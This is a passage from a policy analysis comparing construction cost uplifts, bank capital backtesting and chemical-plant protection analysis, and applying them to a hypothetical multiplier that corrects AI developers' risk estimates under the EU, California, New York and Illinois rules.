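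This is encouraging for uplifts, but it is not evidence for mitigation. Suppose two identical roads each cost £118 million. One had a budget of £100 million, and the other had the same base cost plus a 20% uplift, for a budget of £120 million. Only the second road finished within budget, although their promoters managed them equally well. Larger budgets alone could produce the whole British improvement. Britain and the United States also differ in how they fund, design and build infrastructure, so the method is not the only possible reason for the gap between them.

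Park's result offers some reassurance about gaming. If British promoters had routinely reduced their uplifts without good reason, more of their projects should have gone over budget. But some promoters could have received undeserved reductions without this showing in the average, if a larger group had generous uplifts. Beating the target also suggests that some budgets were larger than necessary, which is close to the actuaries' complaint.

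Other evidence on change over time is thin. De Reyck and colleagues found that Network Rail projects from 2008 and earlier needed significantly different uplifts from later ones, but they did not report the size or direction of the difference. Between 2006 and 2008, Network Rail had introduced a standard way of recording the cost of repeated work, so better estimating is a possible cause. The peer reviewers understood that Oxford Global Projects had also studied trends over time, and asked it to say whether overruns had improved.

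### Whether knowing the causes improves a forecast

Some construction researchers object that reference class forecasting pays too little attention to why projects overrun. They blame scope changes and complex work, both of which vary greatly within any reference class. Defenders of the method reply that the root cause is biased planning. On this view, a team whose scope keeps growing was too optimistic about its scope at the start.

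The dispute matters to anyone deciding whether to give a promoter credit for settling its scope. If the critics are right, settling the scope removes a real cause of overruns, but if the defenders are right, the promoter's belief that its scope is settled may be one more optimistic judgement. The two sides probably disagree less than they seem to, because Oxford Global Projects, which uses Flyvbjerg's own database, accepts that scope changes may explain the extreme overruns.

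The peer reviewers propose a rule that would help under either view. A promoter that makes a major change of scope would return to the strategic outline case, with a new base cost and the full uplift for that stage. The uplifts for other projects would no longer have to cover such changes, so they could be smaller and more reliable. Promoters with a stable scope would benefit without having to argue for a high score.

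The most direct support for the Treasury's list of contributory factors comes from Saudi Arabia. According to Oxford Global Projects' literature review, Allaheim and colleagues (2015) grouped the causes of past overruns on infrastructure projects into four clusters and used them to predict the contingency a project would need. Their model was more accurate than either a flat 10% contingency or reference class forecasting. This suggests that information about causes can improve a forecast. It does not show that promoters can judge before construction how well they have dealt with those causes, which a mitigation factor requires.

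The same review describes a small success for risk assessments that use records of past projects. Liu and Napier (2009) studied 11 projects at Sydney Water, which estimated the cost of each component from such records. Final costs averaged 3.5% below the estimates including contingency, while those of 30 other projects with conventional estimates averaged 5.2% above. The sample is tiny and the two groups contained different projects, so the method may explain only part of the difference.

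Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016) found that forecasts for 56 construction projects were most accurate when the reference class consisted of the same company's earlier projects. This supports the Treasury's preference for using an organisation's own record. Under that approach, effective mitigation would automatically lower the organisation's later uplifts.

The scores still need testing for promoters without a record, and British departments may already have the data to do it. Promoters have been able to use the Treasury's method since 2003, so many of the projects they scored in its first decade must now have final costs. Any department that kept the scoring tables could compare them with those costs.

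## How banks and chemical plants earn credit for their controls

Bank supervisors routinely compare a bank's forecasts of its losses with the losses that followed, and raise its safety requirement if the forecasts were too low. The same kind of comparison would test promoters' scores. Regulators of chemical plants can't wait for accidents, so they check whether a company's protections could all fail together. In both industries, the firm supplies most of the evidence used to decide how much credit it gets, as a promoter does.

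### Capital based on a bank's own estimates

Capital is the funding a bank gets from its shareholders, and it absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers do. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of national supervisors, agrees on minimum capital requirements that each country writes into its own rules. Its 1988 agreement sorted loans into a few broad classes and set a fixed capital requirement for each. A bank that lent €1 million to an ordinary company needed €80,000 of capital, however safe the company was. This had the same fault as a fixed uplift, because choosing safer borrowers did not reduce the capital the bank needed.

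The next agreement, Basel II, let large banks use their own models. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) describes how this worked in Germany from 2007. A bank estimated each borrower's chance of defaulting within a year, and a formula turned the estimate into a capital requirement. For an unsecured €1 million loan to a company with an estimated 0.38% chance of default, the bank needed about €52,000 of capital. If the true chance was 0.54%, it should have held about €61,000.

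Before a bank could rely on a model, it had to use the model internally for at least three years and convince the supervisor that it worked. The bank then had to validate the model every year. These checks were much stricter than the independent verification that HM Treasury recommends for mitigation scores.

### Backtesting and the multiplier

Banks also model the risk of their trading, and supervisors can check these forecasts quickly. A bank calculates its value at risk, the loss it expects to exceed on only one trading day in 100. A day with a larger loss is called an exception. Under the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, supervisors backtest the model by counting the exceptions over 250 trading days, about a year. They use the count to set a multiplier on the bank's modelled risk. An accurate model should produce two or three exceptions a year.

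Suppose a bank's model gives a figure of €100 million. The bank's requirement, excluding separate charges for risks it cannot model, is as follows.

| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier | Capital required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 1.50 | €150m |
| 5 | Amber | 1.70 | €170m |
| 6 | Amber | 1.76 | €176m |
| 7 | Amber | 1.83 | €183m |
| 8 | Amber | 1.88 | €188m |
| 9 | Amber | 1.92 | €192m |
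| 10 or more | Red | 2.00 | €200m |

These multipliers come from the version of the Basel standard that took effect in January 2023. They bind a bank only once its own regulator has adopted them, and Grant Thornton's *The Tower of Basel III* describes implementation across the EU, the UK and the US as fragmented. Under the earlier standard the multiplier ran from 3.0 to 4.0. The new multipliers apply to a different measure, the average loss on the worst days, so the requirement has not simply halved.

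The penalty can do little more than restore the capital a bank should have held anyway. Suppose the right figure is €100 million but the bank's model understates every risk by a fifth, so that it reports €80 million and holds €120 million instead of €150 million. If its daily results follow a bell curve, it should have about eight exceptions a year. Eight exceptions bring a multiplier of 1.88, which raises its capital to €150.4 million, almost exactly what a bank with an accurate model would hold. Starting from a clean record, the bank would also have held €30 million too little capital for about eight months before its fifth exception.

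A bank whose losses exceed its forecasts twice as often as they should still has about a 44% chance of staying in the green zone for a year and escaping any penalty. A bank with an accurate model has about an 11% chance of leaving the green zone. Moving the threshold would reduce one of these errors only by increasing the other.

The multiplier also cannot exceed 2.00. A bank that reported €50 million instead of €100 million could expect about 30 exceptions a year, but its requirement would rise only to €100 million. The main deterrent to a large understatement is that supervisors can forbid the bank to use its model. An individual trading desk must return to the standard rules if it has more than 12 exceptions in a year.

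Some of the smaller rules close loopholes. If a bank can't produce the figures for a day, that day counts as an exception. Supervisors count exceptions separately using the bank's actual results and the results it would have had with the previous day's positions, then use the higher count, so a bank can't hide a bad forecast behind profits from the day's trading. Each trading desk must also show that the daily results calculated by its risk model closely match those from its full pricing system. This check can expose a poor model in a calm year, before any large loss.

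A bank can also fail backtesting through bad luck, because a sudden market shock can cause exceptions even if the bank's model was reasonable the week before. According to Global Trading's *JP Morgan slapped with capital penalty after banks lose $631m*, the Federal Reserve made JP Morgan hold billions of dollars more in market-risk capital after the turmoil that followed the American tariffs of April 2025. Large American banks had record trading revenues in the same quarter.

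### Whether banks understated their risks

Behn, Haselmann and Vig could test whether banks estimated loan risk honestly because banks moved their loans to the new system in stages, as supervisors approved their models. The same company could therefore borrow from one bank whose estimate of the company's default risk affected how much capital it had to hold, and from another whose estimate did not yet affect this. Both banks were estimating the same risk, so their figures should have been about equal.

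Behn and colleagues studied loans from 2008 to 2012 by the 45 banks in their German sample of 1,603 that had adopted internal models. For the same company in the same year, the estimated chance of default was 22% to 29% lower when the estimate affected how much capital the bank had to hold. Correcting a typical estimate by that much would raise the capital required for the loan by 12.5% to 17.5%.

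The estimates were also lower than actual default rates. Among the quarter of model-based loans with the lowest estimates, banks predicted that 0.06% of borrowers would default within a year, and 0.53% did. In a rough calculation, using actual default rates would have added €34.7 billion, or 76%, to the capital required for the unsecured part of the model-based loans. For loans still under the standard rules, where estimates did not affect required capital, the same banks' estimates were close to actual defaults or slightly too high.

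The banks may have known about the gap, because they charged higher interest on the model-based loans, 8.8% on average against 7.9%. Behn and colleagues had to infer these rates, and could do so for only a small part of the sample. A more innocent explanation is that each bank lent most eagerly to the companies its own model overrated. The researchers could not rule this out, but the shortage of capital is the same either way.

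The pattern would have been hard for a supervisor to spot. The understatement was worse on loans that banks made after the reform. Banks did not cut the estimates on existing loans when those loans moved to the new system, a change that would have looked suspicious. Supervisors also examined models one at a time and did not see the interest rates. The key evidence came from comparing two banks' estimates for the same borrower. Nobody can make that comparison for a hospital scored only by its own promoter.

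Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, found a similar problem in trading. They studied 497 quarterly reports from 16 large American, Canadian and European banks between 2002 and 2013. When a bank's equity (its shareholders' stake) fell by one standard deviation relative to its assets, it had about 1.17 more exceptions (losses above its forecast) in the following quarter, compared with an average of 0.54. A weak bank may well hold riskier investments, but those should raise its forecast too, and so should not affect the number of exceptions.

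Banks just past the threshold for the middle zone had almost five times as many exceptions in the next quarter as banks just below it. Begley and colleagues argue that a bank already under extra scrutiny has less to lose from understating its risk again. If they are right, a penalty that jumps at the fifth exception deters banks from reaching five much more than it deters them from going on to six.

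Their figures show that the banks' forecasts were too cautious before the financial crisis and understated risk during it, when supervisors most needed them to be accurate. An accurate model would average 0.63 exceptions a quarter. The banks averaged 0.09 between 2002 and 2006 and 1.52 between 2007 and 2009, and slightly less than 0.63 over the whole period. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova found in *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks* that banks with little equity chose less conservative modelling methods, which suggests one way that banks could understate risk without falsifying anything.

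However, approved models in the German data were better than unapproved ones at separating borrowers who would default from those who would not. Banks that adopted models also increased their lending by about 9% relative to other banks, especially to companies they rated as safe, as the reform intended. These results don't prove that regulation improved risk management, because supervisors approved the best models first. They do suggest that a firm's evidence can help rank risks even when its estimates are too low overall. A regulator could keep the ranking and raise all the estimates to match past outcomes.

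### A cap on insurance and a floor under models

Basel II also let banks model their operational losses, such as those from fraud, lawsuits and computer failures. Insurance against these losses could reduce a bank's capital requirement by at most 20%. If the model produced a requirement of €500 million and the bank's policies seemed to cover €150 million, the bank could subtract only €100 million. A cap made sense because an insurer may dispute a claim, pay late or fail in the same crisis as the bank.

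In 2016 the Basel Committee proposed abolishing these models, and it confirmed the decision the following year. It objected to the whole approach rather than to the insurance credit, because the models were too complex and banks built them too differently for anyone to compare the results. The replacement is a standard formula based on a bank's income and its past losses, though national regulators can choose to leave out the losses. Insurance now earns a bank credit only after the insurer has paid, when the payment reduces the bank's recorded losses. Flyvbjerg similarly wants promoters to earn lower uplifts through the results of completed projects.

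The Committee kept internal models for many other risks but set an output floor to limit the total saving. Banks weight their assets by risk before calculating capital, and a bank's weighted total must be at least 72.5% of the total under the standard rules. Suppose the standard rules give €100 billion and the bank's models give €60 billion. The bank must use €72.5 billion, so at a basic requirement of 8% it needs €5.8 billion of capital instead of €4.8 billion. The Basel timetable raises the floor from 50% in 2023 to 65% in 2026 and 72.5% in 2028, though national timetables differ.

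A floor works even if no supervisor can tell which model is wrong, but it still lets banks understate their risk by a lot. In the German study, the average risk weight was 49.0% for model-based loans and 61.6% for loans under the standard rules. The ratio is about 80%, so a 72.5% floor would probably not have affected a bank with those averages, although the two groups contained different loans. The floor can also be unfair to a bank whose assets really are very safe, because once the bank reaches the floor, it gets no further credit for making them safer.

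### Layers of protection at a chemical plant

In December 2005 petrol overflowed from a storage tank at Buncefield, an English fuel depot, for about 26 minutes before the vapour exploded. Regulators and the fuel industry then adopted layers of protection analysis to decide how much protection a tank needs. An analyst estimates how often something will start to go wrong and multiplies this by the chance that each protective layer fails. The Health and Safety Laboratory (2016) calls the result a mitigated event frequency, which the company compares with a target.

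According to the consultancy Primatech, a safeguard must at least be effective, independent and auditable to earn this credit. GE's *LOPA Workflow* adds dependability, in line with the international standard for these systems. A safeguard is independent if it works regardless of what started the accident or which other safeguards have failed. It is dependable if it fails no more often than the company claims, and auditable if somebody can inspect and test it.

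Suppose a fault starts to overfill a tank once every ten years. An alarm prompts an operator to close a valve, and this response fails one time in ten. An automatic system should also shut off the flow, and it fails one time in 100. If the two safeguards fail independently, both fail one time in 1,000, and the tank overflows once in 10,000 years.

Now suppose both layers rely on closing the same valve, which sticks one time in 200. The layers' failure rates of one in ten and one in 100 already include the sticking valve. When the layers are needed, the valve makes both fail 0.5% of the time, and unrelated failures stop both just under 0.05% of the time. The tank therefore overflows about once in 1,800 years, more than five times as often as the company calculated.

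| Arrangement | Chance that both layers fail | Average time between overflows |
|---|---|---|
| Independent layers | 0.10% | 10,000 years |
| Both layers use one valve | 0.55% | about 1,800 years |
| The alarm depends on the gauge whose failure caused the overfilling | 1.00% | 1,000 years |

Testing each layer separately would not reveal the shared valve, because each layer would still fail as often as the company said. Better training wouldn't solve the problem either, because the tank would still overflow once in 2,000 years even if the operator never missed an alarm. The company needs a second valve or some other way to stop the flow.

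Companies commonly claim credit for layers of protection that are not independent. Chambers and Pearson (2011), in *A Discussion of Some Common Pitfalls*, give the example of a shared valve that can disable two supposedly independent layers. They also warn companies not to claim credit for a gauge's alarm when the accident begins with that gauge failing.

The standard behind the method also caps the credit for a plant's ordinary control system. A company may not claim that the system fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about once in 11 years. Some companies divided the system into parts and claimed credit for one part alone. In an example from Chambers and Pearson, the sensor, the controller and the valve each fail less often than the limit, but their combined failure rate equals it. The cap has to apply to the whole system, or companies can avoid it by dividing the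 system more finely.

#### How well companies applied the method

Companies' own studies were often poor. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) collected 15 studies of fuel tanks and examined seven in detail. Most of the seven used some data that were inappropriate or very uncertain, and some handled dependence between failures inconsistently. Only one tested how much its result depended on its assumptions, and it varied just one of them. The reviewers worked from documents without inspecting the sites, so they may have misjudged some details.

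An industry group published detailed guidance in December 2009, but a second official review still found many of the same faults. Some companies claimed that operators would make a mistake only one time in 1,000, a rate the regulator's specialists considered very low without strong evidence. One engineer did not know where his company's error rates had come from, only that it had always used them. Other companies used data on offshore blowouts to estimate the chance that a petrol cloud would ignite. Chambers and Pearson also warned that past error rates already reflect the precautions in place at the time, so a company that claims extra credit for those precautions counts them twice. The Treasury's upper bounds may have the same problem.

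The reviews do not show that companies exaggerated on purpose. Most of the 2009 studies came from consultants who had generally recommended high-integrity protection anyway, which the reviewers thought sensible given the weak data. The reviews also do not show how often tanks overflow compared with the estimates. To be 95% confident that overflows happen no more than once in 10,000 years, a regulator would need about 30,000 years of operation without one, added up across similar tanks. The regulator could use about 300 successful tests to show that a shut-off system fails no more than one time in 100, but would still have to check separately for shared causes of failure.

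### Rules for uplifts

A floor on uplifts would be the simplest of these rules to administer. If the Treasury adopted the banks' figure of 72.5%, no promoter could reduce a 51% uplift below about 37%. That would allow the example hospital's 39% but not a claim of 4%. However, a trust that had dealt with everything except external influences would also have to keep 37%, even though the Treasury's shares imply 13.8%. A floor based on the outturns of well-prepared projects would be fairer, if departments collected that data.

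Penalties for missed forecasts are harder to copy. A trading desk makes about 250 forecasts a year, while a promoter may make one in a decade. Because some understatements go undetected, the penalty must also be larger than the gain from understating. If a regulator catches half of all understatements, the penalty has to be more than twice the gain. Penalties also work only on an organisation that will need approval again, such as an AI developer with regular releases or a department with many projects. A company created to build one tramway has little to lose by the time the outturn is known.

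Reviewers could start testing whether a promoter's scores are independent now, because the test doesn't need data on how projects turned out. They would ask which single failure could undermine several scores. At the example hospital, a wrong forecast of patient demand would undermine the credit for project intelligence and probably the credit for the business case, since the trust would have planned the wrong services. Those two scores account for £7.75 million of the trust's £12.34 million credit.

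## Calculating a correction for AI developers' risk estimates

Bank supervisors can multiply a bank's risk figure because the bank has to produce one every trading day, but AI regulators mostly have no such figure. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois all have rules on the most serious risks from the most capable AI models, but none of them requires a developer to state a risk as a number. Only the European rules call for a safety margin, and the developer chooses its size. None of the four has a regulator correct developers' estimates, so a scheme that reduces such a correction in return for documented risk mitigation is hypothetical.

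### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as help with biological weapons or the loss of human control over a model. They can do this by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) or, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), by other means. The Commission can enforce these obligations from 2 August 2026.

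A developer that signs the Code must estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* calls this a major advance on current practice, and it probably is. But the estimate may be qualitative, in which case a regulator would have no number to multiply by a correction factor. The Code's examples include a score of "moderate" and an entry that reads "probability: unlikely".

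The developer must then decide whether each risk is acceptable, with a safety margin. The margin must allow for later improvements in the model, people getting around the safeguards, and the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". The optimism-bias uplift is based on this last factor. A developer that cannot find qualified outside evaluators must also allow for the extra uncertainty. But the Code contains no formula for the margin and no record of past assessments from which to calculate it. The developer explains its choice of margin in a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models.

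The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power. Those with yearly revenue above $500 million have heavier duties and must publish their thresholds for dangerous capabilities and summaries of their risk assessments. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident, but it doesn't define how probable a material risk has to be. It also bans materially false or misleading statements about such risks, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. The ban therefore applies to dishonest developers but not to those that are sincerely and reasonably too optimistic, who are the main reason for a correction.

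The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) imposes nearly the same duties, and enforcement starts in January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Illinois followed the same template but is the only one of the three states to require a yearly independent audit, which starts in 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes this as an audit of compliance and internal controls. An earlier text of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, barred developers from making the auditor's pay depend on the result. That would be a useful protection, but an auditor could still confirm that a developer had followed every procedure without asking whether its estimate was too low, as outside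 reviewers did with the Edinburgh tram.

An appendix to the European Commission's Code contains the nearest existing thing to a credit. A developer may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model if it foresees no materially different danger, the new model scores at most slightly higher on simple benchmarks, and no known difference makes it riskier. The developer may then skip outside evaluations and, in some cases, regular updates to its Model Report. If the reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

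A developer can therefore use evidence to get lighter duties under the Code, and can lose them again. The lighter duties reduce testing and paperwork but don't change the risk estimate. The evidence can also be thin. A model that was on the market before the Code appeared can serve as a reference without a full assessment if the developer knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

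### Proposals that come close

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that developers mostly judge whether a risk is acceptable by what the model can do, using this as a proxy for the likelihood and severity of harm. It points to recent work on quantitative risk tiers, which could give a regulator numbers to correct. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that developers submit a risk assessment before a large training run. Independent assessors could review it, and developers might eventually need a regulator's approval for the run. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that explicit limits would encourage rigorous testing. It puts the burden of demonstrating safety on developers and recommends that governments develop the ability to check their claims.

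Together, these proposals would supply a number, a reviewer and a limit, but not a multiplier that falls as a developer produces evidence.

A regulator would also have to decide what the risk estimate should measure. Many developers report marginal risk, the difference between the risk with their model and the risk in some baseline, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds that they choose different baselines. One developer could report almost no risk by comparing its model with others already on sale, while another with an identical model could report substantial risk by comparing it with human performance. Multiplying both figures by ten would not make them comparable.

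### The scheme, with invented numbers

Every figure in this example is invented. A developer wants to release a model, and the regulator asks for the total chance that somebody uses it to cause a catastrophe within a year, given the safeguards that the developer will have in place. The developer multiplies three figures:

- a 1 in 10 chance that a capable group tries
- a 1 in 100 chance that the attempt gets past the safeguards
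- a 1 in 10 chance that the group then succeeds.

Its estimate is therefore 1 in 10,000 a year.

The regulator believes that such estimates are on average ten times too low. It multiplies this one by 10 and gets 1 in 1,000. This is above its limit of 1 in 2,000, so it refuses to allow the release.

The developer can now ask for credit by showing that its estimate is less biased than most. Suppose the regulator thinks the usual tenfold error is the product of a factor of 2 in the chance of an attempt, 2.5 in the failure rate of the safeguards, and 2 in the group's chance of success. For several past releases, this developer predicted how often outside testers would get past its safeguards, and the results matched. The regulator therefore accepts the 1 in 100 failure rate and removes the factor of 2.5. The multiplier falls to 4 and the corrected risk to 1 in 2,500, which is under the limit.

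Evidence about the other two figures could lower the multiplier further, but the regulator never sets it below 2, because nobody can test for some errors, such as omitting a route to catastrophe that no one has thought of.

| | Developer's estimate | Multiplier | Corrected yearly risk | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No credit | 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 1 in 1,000 | No |
| Partial credit | 1 in 10,000 | 4 | 1 in 2,500 | Yes |
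| Minimum multiplier | 1 in 10,000 | 2 | 1 in 5,000 | Yes |

A minimum multiplier is more favorable to a safe firm than the floor that banks face, because a developer at the minimum can still halve its corrected risk by halving its actual risk.

A developer can cancel a multiplier of 10 by dividing its estimate by 10. Fines alone are unlikely to prevent this, because the maximum for a first violation in New York and Illinois is $1 million, at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for the large developers that the laws mainly target. The regulator would need staff who can challenge each of the three figures. It would probably also need to cap how reliable a developer may assume its safeguards to be, like the cap on the assumed reliability of a chemical plant's control system.

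Finally, the scheme restores the full correction after a failure. If somebody gets past the safeguards in a way that the developer had treated as very unlikely, the multiplier goes back to 10 and the corrected risk to 1 in 1,000. That is twice the limit, so the developer has to restrict or withdraw the model until it has better evidence. The six months that the Code allows for replacing a reference model would be too long, because the model would stay on sale at that level of risk.

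The regulator also has to find out about the failure. In the three American states, developers must report "critical safety incidents", which mostly involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. A group that got past a filter but was caught by the police before it hurt anyone would probably not count. The European Commission's Code is better here, since it lists a near miss as an example of a reason to update the Model Report. A developer that expects to lose its credit also has a motive not to report failures, so it would make sense to restore credit sooner to those that do.

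### Why a multiplier and not percentage shares

An uplift of 900% and a multiplier of 10 are the same correction. The difference lies in how the reductions combine.

The Treasury's formula adds up fixed shares of the uplift. That is tolerable for costs, because a bad contractor and a bad site each add their own amount to the bill. But the chance of a rare catastrophe is usually a product of several chances, so the errors in them multiply. In the example, confirming the safeguards figure cut the multiplier from 10 to 4, which removed 600 of the 900 percentage points of uplift. If the other two figures had been right from the start, the multiplier would have been 2.5, and confirming the safeguards figure would have removed all 150 points. Dividing the multiplier by 2.5 gives the right correction in both cases, which no fixed share of the uplift can do.

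The errors can also be much larger than those in construction. The Treasury's highest upper bound, for equipment and software, triples the estimate. Among the German bank loans with the lowest risk estimates, about nine times as many borrowers defaulted as the banks had predicted. Selecting the lowest estimates exaggerates the error, because it also selects those that are too low by chance. An AI regulator would face the same selection, though, since developers will ask for approval only when their estimates are low enough to pass.

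Multiplying a large probability can give a result above 100%. Ten times a 1 in 5 chance, for example, is 200%. A regulator could multiply the odds instead. A 1 in 5 chance is odds of 1 to 4, which would become 10 to 4, a probability of about 71%. For risks near 1 in 10,000, the two methods give almost the same result.

They also do little about a danger that the developer left out. Suppose the developer considers only misuse by customers, estimates that risk at 1 in a million, and forgets that somebody might steal the model. The corrected figure is 1 in 100,000, even if the true risk from theft is 1 in 2,000. The regulator could cover this by adding a fixed allowance for forgotten dangers after multiplying. The size of that allowance would be largely guesswork, but leaving it out amounts to assuming that forgotten dangers add no risk.

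### Counting the same safeguard twice

A regulator could easily make the mistake of lowering the multiplier because the developer has good safeguards, which would count them twice. The estimate of 1 in 10,000 already assumes that the safeguards stop 99 attempts in 100. Without them, the developer's figures would give 1 in 100.

The table shows what should happen to the multiplier when the developer does different things, assuming its errors are otherwise the usual ones.

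| What the developer does | Estimate | Multiplier | Corrected risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Adds a filter that halves the safeguards' failures | 1 in 20,000 | 10 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Proves that its figure for the existing safeguards is right | 1 in 10,000 | 4 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Accepts testers' finding that the safeguards fail 2.5 times in 100 | 1 in 4,000 | 4 | 1 in 1,000 |

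If the regulator also cut the multiplier to 4 to reward the developer for the new filter, the corrected risk would be 1 in 5,000, although the best estimate is 1 in 2,000. The filter works, but the developer may be as optimistic about it as about everything else.

The last row is the AI version of Flyvbjerg's unit-cost test. A developer that has addressed its optimism by accepting a worse figure should have a higher risk estimate than before, and the corrected risk stays the same.

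A new safeguard can justify a lower multiplier if it makes the risk easier to estimate. Suppose the developer stops selling the model to the public and offers it only to 200 laboratories whose staff it has checked. The chance of an attempt falls, which lowers the estimate. The developer may also judge that chance much better because it knows who the users are. This better judgement could justify a lower multiplier, but only if the developer can show that its judgement of such users has been accurate.

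The regulator could prevent most double counting by asking for two estimates, one with the safeguards and one without. The European Commission's Code already comes close to this, since the Model Report must compare the risks with safeguards in place to the risks when the model is "fully elicited", meaning that testers have got it to show the full range of what it can do. In the example, the estimate without safeguards is 1 in 100. The regulator multiplies it by 4 for the errors in the other two figures, which gives 1 in 25. It then raises the safeguards' failure rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 40, and multiplying the two gives 1 in 1,000 again. Evidence about safeguards can now change only the failure rate, so a developer that wants credit for them has to defend that number.

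A developer's own safety margin creates a second risk of double counting. Suppose the developer's best estimate is 1 in 10,000, and it trebles this to 3 in 10,000 as a margin, which the Code encourages. Multiplying by 10 then gives 3 in 1,000, which is three times too high. The British transport department had a similar problem when it applied its uplift to costs that already included priced risks. The regulator should multiply the developer's best estimate, without the margin. Model Reports must include details of the margins, so this should be possible wherever the developer has used numbers.

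### Where the multiplier would come from

The Treasury's uplifts come from small samples, but those samples are of completed projects. There is no record of AI catastrophes to compare with developers' estimates, and if the estimates are even roughly right, such a record won't exist for a long time.

Suppose ten developers each state a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000. If they are right, there is a 99% chance that ten years will pass without a catastrophe. If the true risk is ten times higher, the chance is still 90%. The regulator could therefore learn almost nothing from a decade without a catastrophe about whether to multiply the stated risks by 1 or by 10. To be 95% confident that the yearly risk per developer is below 1 in 1,000, it would need about 300 years without a catastrophe from any of the ten.

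In practice, a regulator would have to build the multiplier from separate factors. It could measure the factor of 2.5 for safeguards, because testers can attack them thousands of times, but it would have to guess the two factors of 2 from expert opinion or other industries, and those guesses could be badly wrong. If developers' estimates are really 100 times too low, even the corrected figure of 1 in 1,000 is ten times too low, and any credit would make the error larger. If this developer's estimate is right, the regulator has blocked a model that is five times safer than its own limit, and the public loses any benefits the model would have brought.

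This is a reason for regulators to publish which parts of the multiplier are based on data, and to give credit only against those parts. Otherwise a developer could receive a carefully calculated reduction in a number that wasn't based on any data.

### Four rules for credit

A regulator could refuse to lower the multiplier at all, or it could lower it for developers that have certain safeguards, have reached a later stage of release, or have a good forecasting record.

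#### No credit

A fixed multiplier is easier to justify for AI risk estimates than a fixed uplift is for construction costs. Spending on prevention raises a construction promoter's base cost, so a fixed uplift penalises the promoter for it. An AI developer's risk estimate includes the benefit of safeguards but not the spending on them, so a fixed multiplier preserves the incentive to invest in them. The strongest reason for letting the British uplift fall therefore mostly doesn't apply to AI. A fixed multiplier also avoids disputes with the regulator over mitigation scores.

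A fixed multiplier discourages candour. The developer that accepted its testers' worse figure raised its estimate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 4,000. With the multiplier fixed at 10, its corrected risk would rise from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 400, so it would look two and a half times as dangerous for being honest. Developers would soon learn not to look too hard for their own mistakes. The best argument for credit in AI is that it could give developers a reason to produce accurate estimates.

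#### Credit by safeguard

This rule is the closest to the Treasury's list of contributory factors. The regulator publishes a list of approved safeguards, perhaps drawn from the European Commission's examples, which include filtering the model's inputs and outputs, training it to refuse certain requests, and giving access to vetted users first. Each safeguard that works reduces the multiplier by a set amount. Developers know these amounts in advance, which could lead them to invest in safeguards they have neglected. New companies can earn the credit as easily as established ones.

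But the rule could count safeguards twice, because the developer's estimate already includes them. It could also give separate credit to safeguards that share a weakness. For example, a filter and the model's training to refuse add less protection together if the same trick in the wording of a request defeats both.

The rule works better if the developer submits only its estimate of the risk without safeguards. The regulator then applies its own tested failure rate for each safeguard, so the developer's opinion of the safeguards doesn't affect the result. That would be a sound system, but the regulator would be estimating what the safeguards achieve itself and would not need to give credit against the developer's estimate.

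#### Credit by stage of release

An AI regulator could follow the Department for Transport's stage table for roads and multiply a developer's risk estimate by 10 before release, by 6 once a limited group has used the model for some months, and by 4 after a year of general use. Each stage produces new information. The rule would cost little to run and would give developers a reason to release powerful models gradually.

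The analogy fails because a road's remaining uncertainty shrinks as work proceeds, while an AI model's exposure to attackers grows with every wider release. Suppose the estimated risk is 1 in 100,000 for the limited group and 1 in 10,000 for the public. Multiplying the first estimate by 10 gives a corrected risk of 1 in 10,000. At general release the multiplier falls to 6, but the corrected risk rises to about 1 in 1,700, six times as high. A regulator that watched only the multiplier would think the risk was falling. It also has no data on how much developers' estimates improve between stages, so it would have to invent the figures 6 and 4.

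The rule is least suitable for a model whose parameters the developer publishes for anyone to download. Nobody can recall the copies, so restoring the full multiplier after a failure would achieve nothing. The regulator has to decide before publication, without reducing the multiplier for stages still to come.

#### Credit by forecasting record

Here the multiplier depends on how accurate a developer's past predictions were, much as a bank's depends on its backtesting results. Of the four rules, only this one measures the bias itself. A developer keeps its credit if its predictions prove accurate, whichever safeguards it uses, and loses credit if it exaggerates, without anyone having to prove that it lied.

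Catastrophes are too rare for the regulator to score predictions of them, so it would have to use predictions that can be checked within months or a few years. Developers could predict how often testers will get past a safeguard. They could also predict when their models will become more dangerous, which signatories of the European Code already do. For each risk with tiers, signatories estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. They must justify the estimate, which may be a range of dates or a probability distribution.

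When scoring forecasts, the regulator should penalise vagueness as well as error, because a developer that predicts "between 2027 and 2040" will rarely be wrong. It should also penalise excessive pessimism. Otherwise a developer could predict terrible test results, get credit when the results were better, and apply the lower multiplier to an optimistic estimate of catastrophic risk.

A good record on one question is also weak evidence of accuracy on another. Accurate predictions of test results support the developer's figure for its safeguards, but not its figure for how many groups will attack, so they justify removing only the factor of 2.5. New companies have no record and would start at the full multiplier, which favours established ones. A newcomer could partly avoid this disadvantage by using outside testers' figures in place of its own.

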